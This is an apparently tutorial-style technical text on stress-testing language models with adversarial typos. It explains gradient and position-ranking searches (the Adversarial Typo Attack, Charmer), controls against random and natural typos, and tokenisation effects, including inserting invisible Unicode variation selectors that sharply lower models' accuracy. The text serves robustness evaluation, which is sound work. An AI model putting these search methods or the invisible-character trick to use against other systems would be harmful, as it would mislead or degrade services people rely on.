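$$\min_{Q_{\text{adv}}} \; -\log p(T \mid Q_{\text{adv}}) = \min_{Q_{\text{adv}}} \; -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(t_j \mid Q_{\text{adv}}, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

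Because the tester already knows every token of *T*, the model can compute all the terms in a single forward pass. Writing out a step-by-step solution takes one pass per token, possibly hundreds for each candidate. The refusal also works with any question, whether the answer is a number, a letter or a yes, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Gan and colleagues add that the refusal's negative wording steers the model away from a satisfactory answer.

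But they score the attack by accuracy, and the failures they show are wrong solutions. A typo may make the model confidently answer 13 instead of 5 without making the refusal more likely, and the search will then discard it. Another typo may make a refusal many times more likely without changing the answer.

The refusal target may also select for the wrong kind of typo. If a question is too garbled for anyone to understand, "I'm unable to answer" is the correct response. A search for refusals will therefore tend to find edits that destroy information, and a check with human readers should remove those edits.

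The target works to some extent, since the searched typos lower accuracy more than random ones do. A likely reason is that damaging an important word raises the chance of both refusals and mistakes. Testers who use this target should count refusals and wrong answers separately. If most of the failures are refusals, the attack has mainly found questions that the model declines to answer, which is weak evidence about its reasoning.

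### Two rounds on a short question

The question below and all the losses are invented. The attack considers three words at a time (*k* = 3), makes four candidates per round (*B* = 4) and stops after two edits (*E* = 2).

*Tom had 9 pens and lost 4. How many pens are left?*

The loss of the refusal on the clean question is 21.0. Suppose the gradient is largest at "lost", "left" and "many". Four random draws give these candidates:

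| Round 1: word | Error | Result | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lost | omit "o" | lst | **19.8** |
| left | "g" for "f" | legt | 20.4 |
| many | "m" for "n" | mamy | 20.7 |
| lost | double "s" | losst | 21.2 |

The attack keeps "lst", which has the lowest loss. It then recomputes the gradient for the edited question, and the three largest values are now at "lst", "left" and the second "pens".

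| Round 2: word | Error | Result | Loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lst | "d" for "s" | ldt | **17.2** |
| pens (second) | "w" for "e" | pwns | 18.1 |
| left | omit "t" | lef | 18.9 |
| left | double "e" | leeft | 19.9 |

The result is "Tom had 9 pens and ldt 4. How many pens are left?" Both edits changed the same word. Few readers would recognise "ldt" by itself, but they could still infer from "left" that the answer is 5. A rule against editing a word twice would have kept "lst" and added "pwns", giving a loss of 18.1.

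The loss fell by 3.8, which makes the refusal about 45 times as likely as before, but its probability has only risen from one in 1.3 billion to about one in 30 million. The model will almost certainly answer, and the tester can't tell from the loss whether its answer will be 5 or 13. The tester has to let the model write its solution to find out.

Edits also build up in a real run of the attack. After eight edits to the MMLU question about objectives, the text still contains the early edits "Tie-bound" and "Brod", whether or not they are still useful, along with "thee", "shoulld" and "Me aaurable".

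### Charmer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose Charmer, an attack that ranks positions rather than words and doesn't use gradients. It tests each position by making an edit with a space. In "left", each test either inserts a space before, between or after the letters ("l eft") or replaces one letter with a space ("l ft"). If the position already contains a space, the test removes it. Charmer keeps the 20 positions where the test edit raises the loss most for the next stage.

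Charmer then tries a deletion and every character of the alphabet at each of these 20 positions, and keeps the candidate with the highest loss. If the model now gives a wrong answer, the attack stops. Otherwise, it tests all the positions again on the edited text and makes another edit, until it reaches the maximum number of edits allowed.

The loss goes up here because it measures failure directly. It is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the right one:

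$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{\hat{y} \neq y} f(S)_{\hat{y}} - f(S)_y$$

If a classifier gives "positive" 0.9 and "negative" 0.1 for a positive review, the loss is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A loss of zero means the two classes are equally likely, and a loss above zero means the classifier is wrong. To attack a language model, Abad Rocamora and colleagues place the review inside an instruction and compute the loss from the probabilities the model gives each class name as the next token. This avoids the mismatch between refusals and wrong answers, but only for tasks in which the model answers immediately, so the method would have to be changed for a model that writes out its reasoning first.

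On the 107-character sentence with a 27-character alphabet, the test edits take 215 evaluations and the second stage takes 20 × 28 = 560. Each edit therefore costs 775 evaluations, about an eighth of the 6,020 for trying every character everywhere. (The film-review data actually contain 55 different characters, so the real figures are 1,335 and 12,040.)

Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions after testing values between 1 and 70 with one edit allowed. More positions always helped, but beyond 20 the improvement was too small to justify the extra time. At every value, the space test found more successful edits than choosing the same number of positions at random, and it added only about a quarter of a second per sentence. The test could still miss positions where a wrong letter does harm but a space doesn't.

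For large language models, the attack keeps only the best position. The second stage then takes 28 evaluations, but the position test still takes 215, nearly nine-tenths of the total. To reduce that number, a modified version first masks each token in turn, then tests only the positions inside the tokens that matter most. Against Llama 2-Chat 7B, this version took an average of 1.5 seconds per film-review sentence.

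They also compared several searches on the language model BERT, with a single A100 graphics processor:

| Search | Review sentence: seconds | Review sentence: edits | News text: seconds | News text: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.22 | 3.74 | 0.81 | 11.75 |
| TextBugger | 1.75 | 5.97 | 1.53 | 19.79 |
| Pruthi's exhaustive greedy search | 4.86 | 2.22 | 49.47 | 6.25 |
| Charmer, one position | 0.34 | 1.74 | 3.12 | 4.85 |
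| Charmer, 20 positions | 1.27 | 1.47 | 8.74 | 3.68 |

DeepWordBug is fast because it doesn't compare misspellings, but it needs more edits to succeed. The exhaustive search is slow on long texts because it evaluates more typos per edit as the text grows. The edit counts don't rank the methods fairly, because TextBugger's include whole-word replacements, Pruthi's search can't change short words or a word's first and last letters, and Charmer often inserts punctuation. With a mistake dictionary in place of Charmer's alphabet, the sentence in the earlier example has only about 700 possible single typos, so trying them all would take fewer evaluations than the 775 that Charmer uses to avoid an exhaustive search. Charmer's position test is most useful when the alphabet is large or the text is long.

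### What greedy search misses

A greedy search can overlook two typos that are harmful only together. The question about Tom's pens contains two clues that the pens are gone, "lost" and "left". If a typo obscures one, the model can rely on the other, so neither typo alone changes the loss much. The search may then edit "many" first and never try typos in both clues together.

Ranking words by the effect of deleting them can make an attack miss other harmful typos. Deletion shows how much the model's output depends on a word, but a misspelling can also add something misleading, as when "youneg" puts the token "you" in place of "young". A word may have a harmful misspelling even if deleting it barely changes the output, and the attack might never try that misspelling.

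These omissions all bias the result in the same direction. Jones and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model gets right under every permitted edit. An attack checks only some of the edits, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under the attack} $$

If a model still answers 60% of questions correctly after an attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be much lower. A successful attack proves that a harmful typo exists, but when an attack fails, the search may have missed one. Pruthi and colleagues give the same warning about their own greedy search.

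A beam search can narrow the gap by keeping the best few candidates after each round instead of one, so a typo that looks second-best at first can still be part of the final set. Keeping five candidates takes about five times as much computation. A method that takes less is to finish the greedy search, then try to replace each typo in turn with a better one. Rerunning a sampling attack with different random draws can also help.

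Testers can estimate how many failures a greedy search misses by also running a full two-edit search on a small sample of questions. A question with 700 possible single typos has about 245,000 pairs, which take around 40 minutes to test at a hundred evaluations a second. If the full search breaks 15 questions out of 30 and the greedy search breaks 14, the greedy search is probably adequate for two edits. If the greedy search breaks only 8, the accuracy reported for the whole test set is much too optimistic.

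### Choosing the batch size, budget, target and stopping rule

The number of candidates a sampling attack needs in each round depends on how many typos are about as harmful as the worst one. Suppose the attack considers ten five-letter words, with eight possible errors per letter, which makes 400 possible typos. A batch of 100 random draws has only a 22% chance of including the most harmful typo, but a 99% chance of including at least one of the worst 20. With 60 draws, the chance of including one of the worst 20 is still 95%. If those 20 are about equally harmful, 60 to 100 draws are enough. If one typo is far worse than the others, it's better to try all 400, because 400 random draws would include many repeats and still miss that typo more than a third of the time.

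A larger batch generally makes the attack stronger, so results for two models are comparable only if the attack used the same number of evaluations per question on both. With batch size *B* and *E* edits, the Adversarial Typo Attack needs *E* × (*B* + 1) forward passes and *E* backward passes. With a batch of 100 and eight edits, it needs 808 forward passes per question. Worked examples in the prompt add computation because the model has to process them too. Gan and colleagues put three examples before each BBH question and five before each MMLU question, and tested only 50 questions per topic to save computation.

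The edit budget should depend on the length of the text. Eight edits badly garble an eleven-word question but would be easy to overlook in a page of text. For a test about honest users, a sensible upper limit to start from is one misspelt word in ten, with no word misspelt twice. The tester can adjust this limit to match real error rates. The tester should also save the question after every round, because a single run with eight edits produces the versions with one, two and four along the way. The tester can then report how accuracy falls as the budget grows without running another search.

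The best target depends on the answer format. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately, Charmer's loss is the natural choice. For step-by-step answers, one option is to save the model's correct solution to the clean question and look for typos that make this solution less likely. This takes one forward pass, like the refusal target, and it relates to the question's content. However, a typo may only make the model word the same solution differently. The most direct method is to have the model answer each candidate several times and count the errors, but this is too slow for a whole batch. A reasonable compromise is to score the batch with a loss that is quick to compute, then generate full answers for the best five or ten candidates. If the model's provider returns text without probabilities, a tester has to count errors throughout or use typos found on another model.

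Charmer and TextBugger stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. The Adversarial Typo Attack makes all *E* edits, so with *E* = 8 the model might answer a question wrongly after four edits but correctly after eight. An estimate of the worst case within eight edits should count that question as a failure. The simplest way to do this is to generate an answer after each round and stop at the first wrong one, which also leaves fewer typos in the question.

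When the model's answers vary from run to run, checking after every round can mistake a chance error for the effect of a typo. If a model gets a question wrong 5% of the time regardless of typos, eight checks have a 34% chance of producing at least one wrong answer, assuming the checks are independent. The tester should therefore rerun each apparent success several times and compare its error rate with that of fresh runs of the clean question. If the two rates are about the same, the search found a chance error rather than a harmful typo.

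## Showing that the noise is worst-case and not merely natural

To show that the search found unusually harmful typos, the tester has to compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ordinary typos, and state clearly what each score measures. A fall in accuracy under attack isn't enough, because the model might have done nearly as badly with any typos.

### Average loss and maximum loss

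In this section, a higher loss means a worse answer. Let *S* be a question and let *D* be a distribution over misspelt versions of it, for example the versions that a large group of typists would produce. A test with natural or random typos estimates the average loss over *D*. A search looks for the maximum loss over the permitted set:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim D}\,[\mathcal{L}(S')] \qquad\qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{S' \in \mathcal{S}_k(S)} \mathcal{L}(S')$$

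The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss is then the probability that a randomly drawn typo makes the model fail, while the maximum loss is 1 if any permitted typo does. Unlike the average, the maximum doesn't depend on how common each typo is, only on which typos the tester permits.

Some theorists think the worst case is too strict a standard. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) suggests that an adversary who searches the whole permitted set may be unnaturally strong, and replaces it with a "lazy" one who draws changes from a distribution. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) proposes making models robust to most changes rather than all of them. For typos, this could mean counting a question as a failure only if more than 1% of the permitted typos break it. A tester can check that without a search.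 If 300 random typos cause no failures, the failure probability is below 1% at 95% confidence.

### Bounding the maximum from both sides

A heuristic search can miss the worst typo, so the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum. A model that withstands the search therefore isn't necessarily robust.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, tested small text classifiers and reported adversarial accuracy separately from oracle accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is the score on the worst typos that a heuristic found, and oracle accuracy is the score after trying every permitted typo. One of their examples, the film-review sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 misspelt versions with up to three neighbouring-key typos. This count matches a rule that permits one wrong key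 for each of the 26 letters, which gives 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three. With five wrong keys per letter, there would be 333,255.

Their alternative to trying everything is to bound the maximum from above. They take the vectors for all the one-typo versions and stretch the region between them until it also covers every version with two or three typos. They then work out the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take anywhere in that region, one layer at a time. If the right class still wins in the worst combination, no permitted typo can change the answer. This costs about as much as running the model twice. The region also contains points that don't correspond to any text, however, so the method can fail to certify a model that is in fact robust. The three scores therefore have a fixed order:

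$$\text{verified accuracy} \le \text{oracle accuracy} \le \text{adversarial accuracy}$$

Huang and colleagues used a shallow network and described verifying large models as an open challenge. Someone testing a large language model will usually have only the adversarial score. If the search finds no failure among 800 candidates, the tester can fairly report that result, but not that the model is robust.

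### Searched typos against random ones

Gan and colleagues ran the most important control for their attack. They picked words and letters at random, drew errors from the same mistake dictionary, and made four edits per question, as the attack did. These are the average accuracies on GSM8K, BBH and MMLU:

| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
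| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B (typos found on another model) | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

Mistral-7B lost 11.9 points with the searched typos and 2.6 with the random ones. Gemma-7B lost 8.3 and 0.3 points, respectively. (The paper gives Gemma-7B's loss under attack as 6.3, which doesn't match its averages.) So most of the damage comes from which typos the attack chose, not from how many it made.

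The gap between random typos and those found by search varies between test sets. On GSM8K, four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 39.2%, about as much as a single typo found by search (38.6%). On BBH, random typos lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, while those found by search lowered it by 10.9.

The search never ran on Vicuna-33B, so that model's 9.7-point loss can't come from typos chosen to exploit its own quirks. But a typo that removes necessary information would also harm every model, and human readers too, so the check with readers is still needed.

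Some of the MMLU figures are inconsistent. In the main results, four searched typos lower Mistral-7B's score from 54.6% to 44.8%, but in the comparison with random typos they lower it from 56.6% to 48.3%. With the main figures, the average loss under attack would be 12.4 points instead of 11.9, which doesn't change the conclusion. The effect of random typos on MMLU is less certain, because Mistral-7B's score with them, 54.8%, is 1.8 points below one clean score and 0.2 points above the other.

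The paper's other baseline, from a toolkit called PromptBench, is not a fair comparison. It uses the DeepWordBug attack to put typos in the instruction before a question, not in the question itself. This lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points, which suggests that typos in instructions did little harm but is almost no evidence of how strong DeepWordBug is. GSM8K has no such instruction, so the PromptBench average covers only the other two test sets, which is why Mistral-7B's PromptBench average, 53.2%, is higher than its clean average over all three.

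The random control also doesn't match the attack's mix of typos. Gan and colleagues report that extra spaces are the most common edits in the benchmark they built with the attack. If extra spaces do more harm than other typos, part of the gap between adversarial and random typos comes from the kind of error rather than its position. A stricter control would count the errors of each kind in the attacked questions and put the same mix in random places.

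### The best of many random typos

A larger imbalance in this comparison is that the attack scores a batch of candidates before each edit and keeps the best one, while the random baseline draws only one. Some of the attack's advantage therefore comes from having more tries.

Suppose that a random set of typos makes the model fail on a given question with probability *p*. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* sets causes a failure is

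$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table gives the chance for other values:

| Failure probability per set | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 33% |

An attack that makes four edits and scores 100 candidates for each scores 400 in total. If random typos break a question 2% of the time, someone trying 400 of them would almost certainly find a failure without using gradients.

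The calculation applies to one question at a time, though. Over a test set with an average failure rate of 2%, the result depends on how the failures are spread across questions. If every question fails 2% of the time, 100 tries per question will break about 87% of the questions. If 2% of the questions fail with any typo and the rest never fail, 100 tries will break only 2%. The usual control, with one random draw per question, gives the same score in both cases.

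The results for Mistral-7B suggest that the failures are unevenly spread. Random typos removed about 5% of its correct answers (2.6 points out of 50.1). If each of those questions had the same 5% chance of failing on each try, 100 tries would break more than 99% of them, but the attack removed only 24%. The comparison is rough, because the 2.6 points are net of any answers that typos corrected. Gan and colleagues' search also looks for refusals, so it may have scored and discarded typos that would have produced wrong answers. The published control can't rule out that trying a hundred random sets of typos on each question, and checking every answer, might break more questions than the attack did.

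A fair control needs two extra measurements. To check whether the search strategy helps, the tester should draw as many random sets of typos as the search scored candidates, rank them with the same loss, and have the model answer the question with the set ranked most harmful. To measure how common harmful typos are, the tester should have the model answer each question with many random sets of typos and record the share of failures. This takes many model runs, but a sample of questions is enough. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester should again run the clean question the same number of times for comparison.

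If the most harmful random set of typos does as much damage as the set found by search, the gradient and the greedy search add little. But that result is more worrying for ordinary users, because harmful typos must be fairly common. If the searched set does far more damage, harmful typos are rare, and the main concern is someone who looks for them deliberately.

### Random changes at the same positions

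Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used a more closely matched control, though for whole tokens rather than typos. They took 300 Wikipedia passages and chose token positions at random. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried them all, and made the swap that raised the model's loss most. If no swap raised the loss, they left the token alone. For every swap, the control put a random vocabulary token at the same position, so the two versions of a passage differ only in which tokens were inserted.

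They ran this comparison on six small models, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. The gradient-chosen tokens did more harm than random ones on every model, whether 5% or 30% of positions were selected. At 30%, the smallest GPT-2's loss per token rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with chosen ones. The chosen tokens also changed the models' generated text more, but by a smaller margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference from the clean output was 0.64 with chosen tokens and 0.57 with random ones.

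Random tokens thus raised the loss about 65% as much as chosen tokens did, whereas random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy only 22% as much as adversarial typos did. The two measures aren't the same, but a difference in this direction makes sense because a random token nearly always destroys the word it replaces, while a random typo often leaves the word recognisable. The loss may also exaggerate the harm, because it appears to cover the whole altered passage, including the swapped tokens. An attack can raise it just by inserting tokens that are hard to predict, even if the model still handles the rest of the passage well.

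In the same paper, when Chan and colleagues let the attack consider only the top candidate by gradient at each position, the loss was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. Most of the attack's advantage therefore came from trying many candidates and keeping the one with the highest loss. But all the candidates were chosen using the gradient. Nobody tried 50 random tokens at each position and kept the one with the highest loss, which would show how much the gradient contributes.

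A tester could adapt this design to typos by replacing each typo the search found with another permitted error for the same letter, such as "sqfe" or "sfe" instead of "szfe". If these control typos do almost as much harm, the choice of word matters more than the choice of error.

### What rare failures mean for a service with many users

The best-of-many calculation also applies when many people use the same model, because together they try many candidates even though nobody is searching for a failure. If 100 people type the same question, each with their own random typos, and each has a 2% chance of getting a wrong answer because of them, there is an 87% chance that this happens to at least one person.

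The questions will usually differ, and so will their failure probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries, where query *i* has its own failure probability *pᵢ*:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

They point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a typo causes a failure in one misspelt question out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 misspelt questions has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a service that receives a million a day will give about 100 wrong answers daily because of typos.

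Whether this matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Each user's risk is still one in 10,000, and for homework help the average is the right measure. For a question about the dose of a medicine, even a few failures a day could be unacceptable, and a search is then a practical way to find examples before users do. The search doesn't measure how often these failures will occur, because that requires a model of the typos people really make.

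Jones, Tong and colleagues propose forecasting other kinds of rare failure by extrapolating from a small test. They estimate the failure probability of each query, take the ten highest, and fit a line that predicts the highest probability among many more queries. When they used at most 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method might work for typos too, provided that the small test draws its typos from the same distribution as users' typos.

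### MulTypo, a model of natural typos

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built the generator MulTypo to imitate such a distribution for 12 languages. The tester sets a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. It then adds them one at a time:

1. It picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely as a four-letter word.
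2. It picks an operation: an insertion 15.25% of the time, or a replacement, a deletion or a swap of neighbouring letters 28.25% of the time each.
3. It picks a position. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
4. It applies the typo and halves the word's weight, so that the typos spread out over the text.

In "jerky", MulTypo's position rule gives "e" a 17% chance of being edited, "r" 22%, "k" 28% and "y" 33%. Like the Pruthi–Jones constraints, MulTypo leaves the first letter intact, but it edits the last letter more often than any other.

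MulTypo can replace a letter only with the key immediately to its left or right, because research on typing found horizontal slips more common. A single edit can't produce "szfe" or "beec", since "z" and "c" are in the row below the intended keys. MulTypo can swap only letters that a trained typist hits with different hands, so "form" can become "from" but "was" can't become "wsa". It leaves numbers unchanged, both as digits and as words, so that a wrong answer won't simply reflect a changed quantity. It has no dedicated operation for missing or extra spaces, and it models only physical keyboards, not phones.

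To test whether the typos look real, Zhao and colleagues showed readers 15 sentences with MulTypo errors and 15 with errors from a generator that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout. Each group had five sentences at each of three typo rates, 10%, 40% and 70%. English readers judged an average of 10.00 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.79 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic, it scored 6.00 and the other generator scored 6.60.

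The study included no sentences with real typos for comparison, so it shows that MulTypo's errors look more natural than errors that ignore the keyboard layout, but not that they look like real typos. The instructions also gave errors influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys as an example of "natural" errors, which may have steered readers towards MulTypo.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, multiple-choice knowledge questions, school arithmetic and translation. Scores fell as the typo rate rose, but by very different amounts. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' average score hardly changed on sentence judgements but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension. In arithmetic, their average fell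 from about 40 on clean questions to about 27 at a 70% typo rate. Some of the arithmetic failures may come from the test's limit of 200 tokens per solution, since a model that uses tokens working out what a typo means could run out before it reaches the answer.

Larger models did better overall, but they weren't always more resistant to typos. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, whereas the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) raised clean scores without making the models more robust. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and typo scores either. The losses also varied widely by language. Gemma's score fell 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but rose slightly in English.

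The most relevant result for choosing a control is the comparison between kinds of noise. Zhao and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model typos from MulTypo, from the layout-blind generator and from a collection of real Wikipedia edits. These are the scores for arithmetic and sentence judgements, averaged over the languages tested:

| Typo rate | Arithmetic: layout-blind | Arithmetic: Wikipedia | Arithmetic: MulTypo | Sentences: layout-blind | Sentences: Wikipedia | Sentences: MulTypo |
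|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |

Models generally coped better with the realistic errors than with the layout-blind ones. On a Qwen model, the difference was statistically significant at every typo rate for arithmetic and reading comprehension, but never for sentence judgements or multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen similar typos in their training text. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and arithmetic may have a simpler explanation. They say the layout-blind generator uses the same operations without the keyboard constraints, but they don't say whether it also avoids numbers. If it doesn't, it would do extra damage to arithmetic questions by changing the quantities.

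MulTypo may also be too mild. The paper places its effect between those of the other two kinds of noise, but the model scored highest with MulTypo in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate. The Wikipedia collection includes some edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a tester who uses MulTypo as the only control could underestimate the effect of ordinary noise and so exaggerate how unusual the searched typos are. Layout-blind errors may be too harsh, which would make the searched typos look less unusual than they are. It's best to run MulTypo alongside random draws from the attack's own dictionary, because MulTypo approximates what users type and the dictionary draws show what the search added.

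### Do worst-case and random errors share a cause?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that an image classifier's average performance under random noise and its worst-case performance reflect the same weakness, rather than being separate properties. If that is also true of typos, a test with random typos would indicate how a model will do under attack, with much less computation.

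Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise to an image, meaning a small random change to every pixel, with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy images wrong, the distance *d* from the clean image to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. But a small colour image has 3,072 numbers, and random changes to all of them add up to a typical distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An error rate of only 1% in random noise therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy image. A search that can choose its direction will find it.

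Real image classifiers aren't linear, but when Ford and colleagues measured several, the nearest errors they could find were at roughly the distances the formula predicts. Training against worst-case changes also made the models handle random noise better, and training on random noise gave some protection against worst-case changes. Several published defences that had failed against attacks didn't help with random noise either.

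However, one model trained on handwritten digits became more resistant to small worst-case changes but not to noise. Training a classifier against worst-case changes also reduced its accuracy on low-contrast images to 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary model. So even for images, whether resistance to worst-case changes comes with resistance to other corruption depends on the kind of corruption.

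The geometry doesn't carry over to typos. Gaussian noise changes every pixel slightly, but a typo changes one letter completely and leaves the others alone. There is no flat boundary in a space of spellings, and no equivalent of moving a short distance in exactly the right direction. The twentyfold gap can't appear either: if four random typos cause a failure, the closest possible failure is one edit away, only four times closer. (One searched typo did about as much harm to Mistral-7B on GSM8K as four random ones, but this compares average accuracies and not distances.)

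A weaker version of the claim may still hold, namely that models which do badly with random typos also do badly with searched ones. Of the three models that Gan and colleagues compared, Mistral-7B's performance fell most with both kinds of typo, Vicuna-33B's fell less and Gemma-7B's fell least. But three models are very few, and the searched typos used on Vicuna-33B were found by searching against a different model.

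Even if the order holds in general, tests with random typos don't show how large the loss under attack will be. On GSM8K, Gemma-7B scored 40.3% with four random typos, slightly above its clean score of 39.9%. With four typos found by search, it scored 29.8%.

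## Tracing how a typo leads to a wrong answer

To find out which typo caused a particular wrong answer, and how, a tester has to rerun individual questions and sometimes look inside the model, because a fall in average accuracy doesn't show either.

### Attributing a single failure

The Regina problem makes a convenient example because it has only two typos, "yar" and "haas", and the model wrote out its steps. A tester could take such a failure apart like this:

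1. Run the clean question and the edited one about 20 times each, with the sampling settings that users get, to rule out a chance error.
2. Undo one edit at a time, leaving the others in place, and rerun each version as often. Then make each edit alone in the clean question.
3. For each edit that matters, list the tokens of the word before and after. Then give the model the correct spelling, cut into as many pieces as the typo produced.
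4. Put a failed solution beside a correct one and mark the first wrong step. Correct that step and let the model continue from there.

Step 2 needs both halves because typos can be redundant. If "yar" and "haas" are each enough to cause a wrong answer, correcting only one of them leaves the answer wrong.

| Undoing the edit | Making only this edit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| restores the right answer | breaks the question | this typo is responsible by itself |
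| restores the right answer | does no harm | it needs another typo to do damage |
| changes nothing | breaks the question | another typo is also enough |
| changes nothing | does no harm | it probably played no part |

A question with eight edits needs 16 extra versions, far fewer than the 256 possible combinations. But twenty runs per version are only enough to detect large effects, because a version that fails 10 times out of 20 could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

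Step 3 requires a model that accepts token IDs directly, which rules out most commercial services. For "youneg", which is two tokens, the comparison would be "young" split into "y" and "oung". If the model answers correctly with the split word but not with the typo, the number of tokens didn't cause the error.

The first wrong step in the Regina solution replaces her name with "A". This may be harmless, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on the name. If the tester restores the name and the model still reverses the relation between the two years in its next step, the reversal has a separate cause. Written steps can omit part of what the model computes, so this test finds the first visible error, which may come later than the first internal one.

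### Unfamiliar splits of correctly spelt words

A typo removes or alters letters, and it usually also changes how the tokeniser splits the word. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the splits alone by giving models correctly spelt GSM8K problems that were split in unusual ways. In one test, every character was a separate token. In another, a program split each word at a random point and tokenised the two parts separately, so "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e".

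| Model | Normal tokens | Random cut in each word | One character per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | – | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | – | 69.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 13.2 points even though every letter was correct, so unfamiliar splits alone can substantially lower a small model's score. But splitting text into one character per token is much harsher than adding a few typos, which leave most words whole. The random cuts are more like typos, and they lowered the scores of the two models tested by less than a point each, even with a cut in every word.

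### Lost and altered letters

The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, adds two kinds of damage to the letters themselves. One shuffles all the letters of a word. The other puts four typos into the same word: a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion. "World" can become "w0adl", which is a good deal worse than an ordinary slip. These are Qwen3-30B's scores on GSM8K when it answers without extended reasoning:

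| Share of words changed | Four typos per word | Shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 40.7% |

Zhuo and colleagues rate shuffling as the more disruptive of the two for the tokeniser. Yet it does less harm, presumably because a shuffled word still has all its letters. When they applied the four kinds of typo separately, deletion did the most damage and insertion the least, which also fits. (GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may partly recognise a shuffled problem from its training text. That would flatter both columns, but probably not equally.)

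So for a fairly large model, the lost or altered letters probably matter more than the split. The two causes can also combine. In another test, Qwen3-30B scored 3.2% when the experimenters inserted one capital "A" after every character, lower than when they inserted two. The tokeniser had often merged the single "A" with a real letter into one token, and when the experimenters forced every character into its own token, the anomaly disappeared. Models seem to have more trouble recovering the original text when a token mixes right and wrong letters than when the same letters are in separate tokens.

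### Invisible characters and how models recover words

Most of the paper's evidence about how models recover words comes from tests with invisible characters rather than typos. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", which normally modify the symbol before them and don't show on the screen. Zhuo and colleagues inserted one, two or three of them, chosen at random, after every visible character. The problem looks unchanged to a reader, but the model receives each letter separately with noise in between.

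| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

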